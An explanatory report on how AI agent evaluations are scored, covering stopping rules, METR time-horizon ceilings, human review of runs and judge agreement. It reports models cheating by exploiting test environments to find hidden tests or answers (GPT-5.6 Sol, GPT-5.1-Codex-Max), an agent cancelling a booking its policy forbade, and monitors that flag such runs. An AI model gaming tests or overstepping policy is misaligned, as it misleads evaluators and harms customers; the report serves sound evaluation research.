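| Knowing which model is running and expecting it to fail | Inferred from people's general tendency to read unclear evidence as confirming what they expect |
| More patience with a favoured system | Inferred from the same tendency |
| Cost pressure | Yakefu and colleagues give saved time as the reason for their retry limit, but don't measure its effect on scores |
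| Stopping at a favourable moment | Cim and colleagues' coding runs show that stopping at the first correct patch can add about 4 points; that operators choose such moments is an inference |

Evaluators usually protect against this by hiding the model's identity and mixing up the order of trials. Ankile and colleagues ran every policy from the same starting position under an anonymous label, then reshuffled the labels for the next position. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) used a similar procedure to spread changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention across all the policies. Order matters because conditions can change a great deal. One policy tested by Kress-Gazit and colleagues succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after someone reorganised the lab, it failed all 8 trials from the same starting positions.

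Blinding works less well when models behave in recognisable ways. SmolVLA froze in 47% of Cowling's trials and another policy, ACT, never did, so a blinded operator would probably have learned to tell them apart. Operators may also recognise coding agents by their writing style.

Evaluators can also leave the operator fewer decisions. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a robot arm moves a chess king from square to square. A trial ends when the policy switches to its final stage, or after 60 seconds, which counts as a failure. The operator only resets the king and grades the furthest milestone the robot reached. The operator never discards a failed trial, and repeats a trial only for a setup fault, such as the king starting on the wrong square. Without this rule, an operator who looked for setup faults only after failures would void more failures than successes.

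*AutoEval* (2025) uses software to judge and reset robot trials. A person had to intervene about three times per 24 hours, for example when an object had fallen out of the robot's reach.

### Forty minutes on a failing command

Suppose a coding agent has a two-hour limit and needs to download a software package. After 40 minutes, it has made 20 attempts, and all have failed with the same network error. The server may come back at minute 50, or the agent may switch to a different package at minute 70. It's also possible that the address in the command is wrong and the agent will never correct it.

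| Rule | What happens | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when stuck | The operator stops the run at minute 40 and records a failure | The agent might have recovered; another operator might have stopped at minute 15 or minute 90 |
| Stop after five identical failures | The harness stops the run at minute 10 and records a failure | The agent has even less time to recover; an agent that changes an irrelevant detail each time never triggers the rule |
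| Run to the limit | The run continues for up to 80 more minutes | The extra time may be wasted; the verdict is still wrong if a fault in the test environment caused the error |

None of these rules identifies the cause of the error. The run should be void if the evaluator's own network is broken, even if it reaches the limit, but should count as a failure if the agent typed the wrong address. The operator can often find out which happened without touching the run, by trying the same download from another machine. Repairing a broken network restores the intended test conditions, but the agent has already lost 40 minutes, so repeating the run is fairer than letting it continue. Telling the agent the correct address would count as helping it.

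The choice between the rules also depends on how often such runs recover. Suppose 100 runs reach this point and 5 would still succeed. Stopping them all at minute 40 saves up to 133 hours of running time but records 5 false failures. That may be worthwhile when comparing prompts, but not when testing for dangerous abilities.

For comparing agents, stopping each run after a fixed number of repetitions is better than relying on an operator's judgment because it gives every agent the same number of chances. This rule can still favour some agents, since it will stop more runs that would have succeeded for an agent that succeeds by retrying than for one that quickly tries something else.

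## How do stopping rules create ceilings on measured ability?

A ceiling effect occurs when a test can't measure differences in ability above some level. A stopping rule can cause one by ending runs that would have succeeded and counting them as failures. Letting every run finish removes this ceiling, while making the tasks harder does not. A ceiling can also occur because the tasks are so easy that agents already solve all of them, and in that case the evaluator needs harder tasks because letting runs finish won't help.

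### A perfect agent that scores 95%

Suppose an agent would succeed in a share p of its runs if the evaluator let them all finish. A stopping rule wrongly fails a share a of those successes and wrongly passes a share b of the failures. (In the earlier score-shift formula, a and b were shares of all runs.) The recorded successes consist of the true successes that survive the rule and the failures that it passes by mistake:

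measured rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

If a is 5% and b is zero, an agent that never fails scores 95%. A step limit also creates a ceiling. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 runs succeeded within 50 steps and 15 more would have succeeded later, so a is 15/75, or 20%. An equally slow agent that never fails would score 80%. A faster agent would lose fewer successes to the same limit, so its ceiling would be higher.

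This kind of ceiling narrows the gaps between scores, but strong agents can still be told apart. If a is 5%, an agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time scores about 94%, and a perfect agent scores 95%. Someone who knew a and b could recover the true rate as (measured rate − b)/(1 − a − b), but estimating a requires full runs, which the rule is meant to avoid.

The errors are a bigger problem for anyone studying an agent's failures. At the same 5% error rate, false failures make up about 5% of the recorded failures of an agent that truly succeeds half the time, about half for an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, and about five in six for one that succeeds 99% of the time. A developer studying a very good agent's recorded failures would mostly be reading runs that would have succeeded if they had not been stopped.

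If two agents have the same error rates, a and b, the gap between their measured scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. If a is 5% and b is 3%, a 10-point lead becomes 9.2 points. The ranking stays the same as long as a + b is less than 1.

A stopping rule can reverse the ranking of two agents if its error rates differ between them. Suppose one agent truly succeeds on 80% of runs and another on 78%. If the rule wrongly marks 5% of the first agent's successful runs as failures and 1% of the second's, and never passes a failed run, the agents score 76.0% and 77.2%. This could happen if the better agent spends a long time reading code before its first edit and so looks stuck.

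### What EarlyEval did to the strongest agents

Shi and colleagues list how much EarlyEval changed the scores of the top three agents in each test. The TerminalBench and Toolathlon figures come from the failure classifier alone, so b is zero in those cases.

| Test | Change for the three top agents (points) | Average change for all agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 3 Pro −1.4, GPT-5.2 High −0.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.2 | +0.8 |
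| TerminalBench, no shared model in training | Claude Opus 4.5 in three harnesses: Terminus-2 −3.6, Claude Code −1.2, OpenHands −4.6 | −2.0 |
| TerminalBench, no shared harness in training | The same three agents: −0.4, −2.8, −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.5 −1.9, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −2.2, Gemini 3 Pro −1.2 | −0.9 |

Ten of these twelve results are worse than the average for their test, which could happen even if the classifiers judge strong agents as accurately as other agents. When b is zero, an agent loses p × a, so an agent that succeeds more often loses more at the same a. Suppose the 37 TerminalBench agents succeeded 40% of the time on average. An average loss of 2.0 points would then mean that a was 5%, and an agent that succeeded 60% of the time would lose 3.0 points at the same a. The three Opus 4.5 agents in the test with no shared model lost 3.1 points on average.

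The 40% and 60% are invented. Shi and colleagues do not report each agent's true success rate, so a reader cannot calculate the value of a for each one. TerminalBench has about 183 runs per agent, so the three losses correspond to only roughly seven, two and eight runs, against an average of about four. Chance could account for much of that spread. With no shared harness in training, the Claude Code agent lost the most of the three instead of the least.

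Results on SWE-bench Verified are a slightly stronger hint that EarlyEval wrongly fails some strong agents more often than other agents. At the 0.75 threshold, it correctly identified successes in 44% of all runs, so at least 44% of runs truly succeeded. At the recommended threshold, it wrongly marked 0.48% of all runs as failures, which is at most about 1.1% of the successful runs. At that rate, even an agent that solved every task would lose only about 1.1 points, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 1.4. On 500 tasks, though, that difference is only one or two runs.

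The results show that the same model can lose many more points in one harness than in another. In the TerminalBench test with no shared model, the OpenHands agent lost 3.4 points more than the Claude Code agent. If the OpenHands agent had truly been 3 points ahead, it would have scored 0.4 points behind. The size of an agent's loss doesn't reliably predict its change in rank, which depends on how close its neighbours' scores are. The Claude Code agent lost the least but moved two places, while the Terminus-2 agent lost 3.6 points and kept its position.

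### What a pass mark throws away

An evaluator can also limit what a score measures by ending the run once the work is good enough. Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and the run ends when the program is twice as fast. An agent that had no further ideas gets a score of 1, and so does an agent that would have gone on to make the program ten times as fast. The quality of the work is censored, because the evaluator knows only that each agent at least doubled the program's speed.

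A pass mark can hide large gains. Opus 5 got better at detecting AI-written text when Sonthalia and colleagues stopped enforcing their token limit, but a pass mark of 0.7 would have hidden the improvement because the model's average score was already above 0.7 with the limit enforced.

Recording when each agent reached the mark shows which got there sooner, but not how much further either would have gone.

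Scores also hide differences in reliability when an evaluator allows several attempts at a task and stops at the first success. With up to three independent attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time passes 87.5% of tasks, and one that succeeds 90% of the time passes 99.9%, so a 40-point difference in reliability becomes a difference of about 12 points in score. Skipping further attempts after a streak of successes can also hide unreliability, though to a lesser extent. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row about a third of the time.

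METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, normally makes six attempts at each of its tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who stopped at the first success could not have distinguished the tasks with mixed results from those GPT-5 solved every time.

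A pass mark also hides differences below it. In one of METR's newer tasks, models design AI evaluations for METR to use in its research, and staff score the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR judged none of the designs good enough to use. A score based only on whether the designs were usable would show no progress. But on METR's graded scale, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline above the bar".

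### When the tasks run out

METR's best-known measurement has a ceiling that comes mainly from its tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent succeeds with a given probability. It says nothing about how long the agent itself runs. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths:

P(success) = σ(k(ln h − ln t)).

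Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, σ is the logistic function from the calibration formula, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A single time horizon doesn't show how steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon* gives METR's first estimate of that model's 50% horizon as about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had published at the time. But the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, below the 32 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Someone who needed dependable results on short tasks might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, despite its shorter 50% horizon.

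Estimating an agent's horizon h requires both tasks it mostly solves and tasks it mostly fails. If it solves nearly everything, the data give a lower bound on h but hardly limit how high it could be. METR's first upper bound for Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, which METR considered too high and attributed to a shortage of long tasks. The next version of METR's test had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, out of 228 tasks in total. The upper bound fell to about 12 hours, while the estimate changed little, to 5 hours 20 minutes.

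That improvement did not last long. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR put its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and says the suite was nearly saturated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable; only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

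Near the ceiling, the result depends more on how analysts fit the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When analysts extend the curve past the longest tasks, they have no data to show whether difficulty flattens again there.

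This also happens on other sets of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures how well models answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra got at least 98% of answers right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5, which made the usual curve a worse fit.

Giving agents more tokens cannot fix a shortage of hard tasks, and may make it worse by letting agents solve the few that remain. UK AISI kept its low token limit for tracking cyber abilities, which stopped agents from running out of hard tasks, but it accepted that the limit itself would cap the ability it measured.

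METR added longer tasks and published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had called its earlier measurements unreliable above 16 hours. According to Faisal, recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the human times in the new suite are less certain, because Faisal also reports that they are mostly estimates.

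Measuring those times would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In the previous suite, METR already lacked reliable human timings for 26 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated their lengths instead.

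### When people give up

Where METR does have human timings, it estimates a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts, leaving out people who ran out of time or gave up. Those attempts are censored, like agent runs that are stopped early, and excluding them tends to make tasks look shorter than they are.

Suppose three experts attempt a task. One finishes in 4 hours, one finishes in 9, and the third gives up after 12. If the task's length is measured as the geometric mean of the successful times, it is √(4 × 9), or 6 hours. If the third person had kept going and finished, they would have taken more than 12 hours, and the mean of all three times would be more than 7.5 hours. An eight-hour time limit would reduce the measured length further, to 4 hours, because only the fastest person would have finished.

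An agent that solves this task is therefore doing something harder than its recorded length suggests. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises agents' time horizons by 28% to 47%. Horizons could also be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals usually differ from one another.

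However, METR thinks its task lengths probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires know less about each project than someone who works on it every day. That would make agents' time horizons too long as a measure of professional work.

METR also treats people and agents differently. It counts an agent's failed runs against its success rate but leaves out people's failed attempts. If only half of the experts who tried an 8-hour task finished it, an agent that succeeds half the time is as reliable on that task as they were.

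These problems affect the length of the horizon much more than how fast it grows. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR recorded, every agent's horizon rises by 40% and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The growth rate would change if the error were larger for long tasks than for short ones. People may be more likely to give up on long tasks, and METR may have assigned stronger experts to harder ones. Either would make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, which would understate both the newest agents' horizons and the growth rate. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test whether stronger experts had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for it.

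## How do human reviewers rule on cheating, faulty tests and broken runs?

A run's automatic score can be wrong. The agent may have cheated by exploiting the test or breaking the task's rules to raise its score. The tests may accept bad work or reject good work, or a server fault may have spoiled the run. Automatic scoring misses many of these cases, so some evaluators have people review the runs, and their rulings can change a result greatly. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) was about 11 hours under one ruling on cheating and more than 270 hours under another.

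### How METR reviews its runs

At six runs per task, an evaluation by METR involves about 1,000 runs. These runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

After the runs finish, METR checks them for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag some suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to their scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

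In METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor built on GPT-5 read 385 runs and flagged 27. Human reviewers ruled that 14 of those were cheating. METR rescored the 14 as failures, which lowered the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. METR changes a score this way only if the cheating is unambiguous and made the run look successful.

Since 13 of the 27 flags were false alarms, the monitor could not have replaced the reviewers. But the reviewers depend on the monitor, because they are unlikely to read a cheating run that nobody flags. The monitor caught 95% of known examples of cheating by other models, but people had already found those examples, so it may catch less of the cheating that is harder to spot.

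To check whether the token budget was large enough, METR calculated what the time horizon would have been with lower limits, counting unfinished runs as failures. The model had 32 million tokens per run, but its time horizon increased little beyond 5 million, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. For some models, the score jumped just before the limit because the harness reminded them to submit their work. In some of those runs, the agent apparently had a working solution that it had not yet submitted.

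METR also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Some of these had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools that the agent did not have. Leaving out all seven raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure "highly biased" because it investigated only failures, which will reveal tasks that are unfairly hard but not tasks that are unfairly easy. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

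### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some runs, the model exploited the test environment to learn about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Verdict on runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
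| Void (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Two of them are far above its 16-hour limit for reliable measurements, and the confidence interval for the lowest one extends well past that limit.

Counting cheating as success multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by at least 24. Seven months earlier, it would have raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon by only about 40%.

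Leaving out the cheating runs left METR with no data at all for several long tasks. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an agent makes six runs at each of three long tasks:

| What happened in the six runs | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs left out | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest successes, 4 honest failures | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 4 runs with cheating, 2 honest failures | 0 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
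| 6 runs with cheating | 0 of 6 | no data | 6 of 6 |

The task on which the agent always cheated can count as strong evidence that it cannot do such work, strong evidence that it can, or no evidence. If enough long tasks are removed, a strong model solves most of those that remain, and the suite runs out of hard tasks sooner. That can push the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

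### The case for each verdict

The evaluator wants to know how often the cheating runs would have succeeded if the agent had been unable to cheat. As with runs cut off by a limit, counting them as failures assumes that none would have succeeded, counting them as successes assumes that all would have, and voiding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the agent's honest runs at similar tasks.

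Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the rules were clear. The agent had a fair chance to do the task, and an evaluator who wants to compare honest work should not reward it for doing something else. But an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved because cheating was quicker, so the 11.3-hour figure may understate what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done honestly. Undetected cheating would inflate the figure.

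Voiding a run makes most sense when the evaluator left the answer easy to find. The run then gives little evidence of whether the agent could have solved the task, and the evaluator is partly to blame. But agents may cheat mostly when they are stuck, and leaving out those runs would reward cheating, just as leaving out cut-off runs rewards stalling.

Scoring a cheating run as a success is hard to defend as a measure of software ability, because exploiting a test does not produce the software the task required. But it can be useful as a deliberately high estimate. When METR counted all of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's successful cheating as legitimate and also removed the seven problematic tasks, the time horizon rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes. METR still considered this far from concerning, so its safety conclusion did not depend on the reviewers' rulings. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent estimate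 was too high to rule anything out.

The verdict also affects how the model compares with its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other verdicts would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress, rather than its own measurement, to decide whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and so would not enable fully automated AI research. The scores and the trend are weaker evidence, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend cannot be used to detect a model that departs from it. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions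 in response.

For a published score, counting cheating runs as failures seems the best default, with the other two results reported alongside. An evaluator with more time could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and repeat the runs. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so these changes might produce more usable data. The evaluator would also have to rerun other models on the changed tasks to keep the comparison fair.

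### Passing the tests with work that nobody would use

Agents can also pass the tests without cheating but produce work that isn't ready to use. *Test-based scoring* measures only whether the code passes a set of automatic checks. In *holistic scoring*, a person judges whether the work as a whole is good enough, including its documentation and how easy it will be to maintain.

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared test results with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the tests written by the projects' developers in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged without more work.

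Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four usable, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks from scratch, so the incomplete work was still useful. Four submissions are a very small sample, though. If half of all passing submissions were good enough, four in a row would still fall short one time in sixteen.

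A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), suggests that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four people who maintain projects used in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR adjusted its estimate for inconsistent reviewing.

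To make that adjustment, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the test-based ones. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

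Some of the rejected patches only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. A patch that does not fix the bug is a false success even if the only standard is whether the code works. The opposite error, in which a valid fix fails the tests, was rarer. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found this error for only one bug.

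These results don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. METR found only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

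An evaluator who promised only to test whether the bug was gone can fairly count a patch as a success if it fixes the bug but isn't ready to use. A score of 60% then doesn't mean that developers could use 60% of the agent's patches.

### When the tests themselves are wrong

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro to find out how often its tests were at fault. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and two groups of reviewers then examined those tasks separately.

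In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced software engineers judged each task from the instructions, tests and reference solution before they looked at the automatic analysis, which made them less likely to just agree with it. They passed on disagreements and uncertain cases for further review, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

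The faults bias scores in both directions. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, so they reject correct solutions. Others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers judged insufficient checking to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI agents that reviewed the benchmark put the figure at 4.1%.

The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must pass at least a third of the broken ones, because they fail only 19.7% of all tasks. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and in others the model may have guessed a requirement that the instructions left out. An evaluator who reviewed only the failures would miss both. The engineers also looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so the other 445 may contain more faults.

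An evaluator who finds a broken task can leave it out for every agent or repair it and score every agent again. OpenAI instead withdrew its support for the whole SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, which it had recommended only months earlier in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Dropping a whole benchmark avoids hundreds of separate rulings but also discards the tasks that work.

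### Which broken runs to repeat

An infrastructure fault usually calls for a void verdict and a new run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how they handled such faults in *Accelerate Bench*. Their benchmark has 32 tasks in which an agent gets eight hours to make a scientific program run faster. A correct program's score is the fraction of running time it saves, so one that runs twice as fast scores 0.5.

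In the benchmark's first version, eight agents each needed three scored runs per task, or 768 in total. Liu and colleagues list what happened to every run:

| What happened | Runs | Scored? |
|---|---|---|
| Among the three chosen runs for its agent and task | 768 | yes |
| The model provider's service failed despite retries | 215 | no |
| The infrastructure cancelled the run | 108 | no |
| The infrastructure caused an error during the run | 18 | no |
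| The run ended with an unexplained error | 4 | no |
| The scoring program failed or gave no result | 4 | no |
| Valid, but not among the three most recent | 65 | no |
| Replaced by a run that continued from it | 13 | no |

The 427 unscored runs make up 36% of the total, enough to allow substantial bias if someone chose which runs to keep by their scores. Liu and colleagues instead kept the three most recent valid runs for each agent and task, regardless of score. For the main results, they always used the run with the middle score of the three, which gives an agent little advantage.

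Liu and colleagues score a run as usual if the agent caused the problem by producing wrong output or running out of memory or time. This is reasonable because the memory and time limits are part of the task, and a good agent should work within them. In the current version, the scoring program still tests whatever the agent has left behind after a timeout, so the run doesn't automatically get a zero.

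Two details of the first version could have helped some agents. A run that continued from an interrupted one got a new eight-hour limit, so the agent could work for more than eight hours in total. In an earlier set of 91 such continuations, ten each did so. Also, only the three most recent runs counted, so anyone who had seen the scores could have kept adding runs until the last three looked good. Nothing suggests that Liu and colleagues did this, but using the first three valid runs would have ruled it out.

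The current version has a stricter rule. Each agent makes one scored run per task. If an infrastructure fault ruins that run, a replacement chosen in advance takes its place, and the replacement's result counts whatever it is.

Even this rule may not remove all bias, because longer runs are more likely to be hit by a fault. If an agent sometimes finishes in one hour and sometimes in seven, outages will ruin a larger share of its long attempts, so the scored runs will include too many short ones. The effect on the score depends on whether the agent does better in long runs or short ones.

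A safety system can interrupt a run even when the agent has made no mistake and there is no outage. Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs because it classified them as cybersecurity or biology work. The harness would normally have passed such requests to another Claude model, but the researchers' setup sent every request to the model under test, so the runs ended.

Opus 5.5 scores 59.4% if the three runs count as failures, 65.6% on the other 29 tasks alone, and 65.2% if Claude Sonnet 5.5's results on the three tasks replace the missing ones. Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 67.4%, so Opus 5.5 comes second in every case, but the gap shrinks from 8 points to about 2 if the three runs don't count as failures. The 59.4% score is right for someone who would use the model in exactly this setup, but it understates how well the model can speed up programs. Liu and colleagues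 publish all three figures.

### How repeated runs can favour a system

Discretion over repeats is risky because people look harder for an excuse when a run has failed. Suppose an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs. After each failure, the evaluator looks for a technical problem, finds one in a share r of cases and repeats those runs once. The expected score is

p + (1 − p)rp.

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the score rises from 50% to 55%. A competing agent that is just as good will appear 5 points worse if the evaluator accepts all its failures. Each repeat may have a plausible reason, such as a slow server. The bias arises because successful runs had slow servers too, and nobody repeated those. If the evaluator repeated the same share of successes, the expected score would return to 50%.

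Accelerate Bench's results show how much an evaluator could raise a score by choosing which complete set of runs to report. In the first version, the agent using Hy4-Preview scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2% in three rounds, and its published score was 36.5%. Reporting only the best round would have put it almost level with GPT-6 Astra, which led with 40.3%.

Repeating only the scoring can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues scored 173 finished programs twice more without changing them, and ten were correct one time and incorrect the other. Most of these ten had errors close to the allowed limit, so small differences between tests determined whether they passed. An evaluator who rescored only the failures would turn some of them into successes and never discover that some successes could have failed.

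The person who decides whether to void a run should not know its score or which agent produced it. A fault that would void a failed run should also void a successful one, and vice versa. This will sometimes mean discarding a success that looks sound, for example when the agent solved the task despite a long outage. An evaluator who finds that too wasteful can keep runs with that kind of fault, as long as the failures count toward the score too.

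## How far do judges of agent runs agree?

When two people judge whether an agent completed its task, they usually give the same verdict on 84% to 99% of runs. They agree less often on whether the agent followed a policy, or on which of two pieces of work is better. Such percentages can overstate how reliable the judges are when nearly all runs end the same way. METR has several people review a run before it changes the run's score because of cheating. A second reviewer helps only if the two judge independently and can recognise the right verdict.

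### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of runs on which two judges give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers judge 100 runs:

| | Reviewer B: success | Reviewer B: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: success | 90 | 4 |
| Reviewer A: failure | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 runs, or 92%. But each reviewer called 94 runs successes, and two people who handed out verdicts at random at that rate would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

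κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two judges who each labeled 94% of runs successes at random would agree on success in 0.94 × 0.94 of the runs and on failure in 0.06 × 0.06, so pₑ is 0.8872. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.8872)/(1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

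If the reviewers had agreed on 46 successes and 46 failures and split the other 8 the same way, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.84. The original example has the same number of disagreements but a lower kappa, because almost all the agreement is on successes, which are easy to match by chance.

The low kappa matters to a developer who wants to study the agent's failures, because the reviewers agreed on only 2 of the 10 runs that at least one of them called a failure. It doesn't matter to someone who needs only the agent's score, since both reviewers put that at 94%.

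A common alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses the same formula but sets chance agreement to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of runs that the two reviewers call successes. In the example this is 0.1128, which gives an AC1 of 0.91. But AC1 can be too high. If one reviewer passed all 100 runs and the other failed 6 of them, kappa would be 0 but AC1 would be about 0.94, even though the first reviewer never identified a failure.

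Reporting agreement separately for each verdict is often clearer. In the example, when one reviewer recorded a success, the other agreed 96% of the time, compared with 33% for failures. If evaluators publish the four counts, readers can calculate all these measures themselves.

With three or more judges, researchers use statistics related to kappa. *VABench* (2026), a test of agents' spatial skills, reports Fleiss' kappa alongside AC1 and notes that kappa understates agreement when most verdicts are the same. *Counsel* (2026), in which people rated model judges' assessments of agent runs, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.78.

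### A judge that is consistent but often wrong

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, scored the same 2,160 runs in four ways. The runs come from tau2-bench, where an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers and can change a database. Two OpenAI models attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four setups, which differed in the safety checks that the software made before a database change. The four scoring methods were:

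- Native scoring, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the agent's actions with a stored correct answer.
- A model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the agent's tool calls, then passes or fails the run.
- The same model judge also receives the airline's or shop's policy.
- A rule-based check compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened.

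In one run, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Native scoring recorded a failure because the final database was wrong, while the model judge recorded a success. The rule-based check flagged the run because the agent had made a change when the task called for none.

| Comparison | Same verdict |
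|---|---|
| Model judge, asked twice about the same run | 98.2% |
| Model judge and rule-based check | 78.2% |
| Native scoring and rule-based check | 76.1% |
| Native scoring and model judge | 56.2% |

When the model judge and native scoring disagreed, the judge had nearly always passed a run that native scoring failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 of the runs that native scoring passed. Kappa was about 0.07, so the two methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with native scoring on 53.4% of them.

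Such a judge would also have agreed with itself 100% of the time. The 98.2% figure therefore shows that the model judge's errors are stable, but they could still be common. Consistency is still worth measuring, because a judge that gives the same run two different verdicts must be wrong at least once.

The low agreement does not show which method was wrong, so Im and a colleague from the same company independently judged 120 of the runs. They read the policy, the customer's background, the full conversation, and the database changes with their results. They did not see which model or setup had produced each run, the stored answer, or any other method's verdict.

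| Question | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
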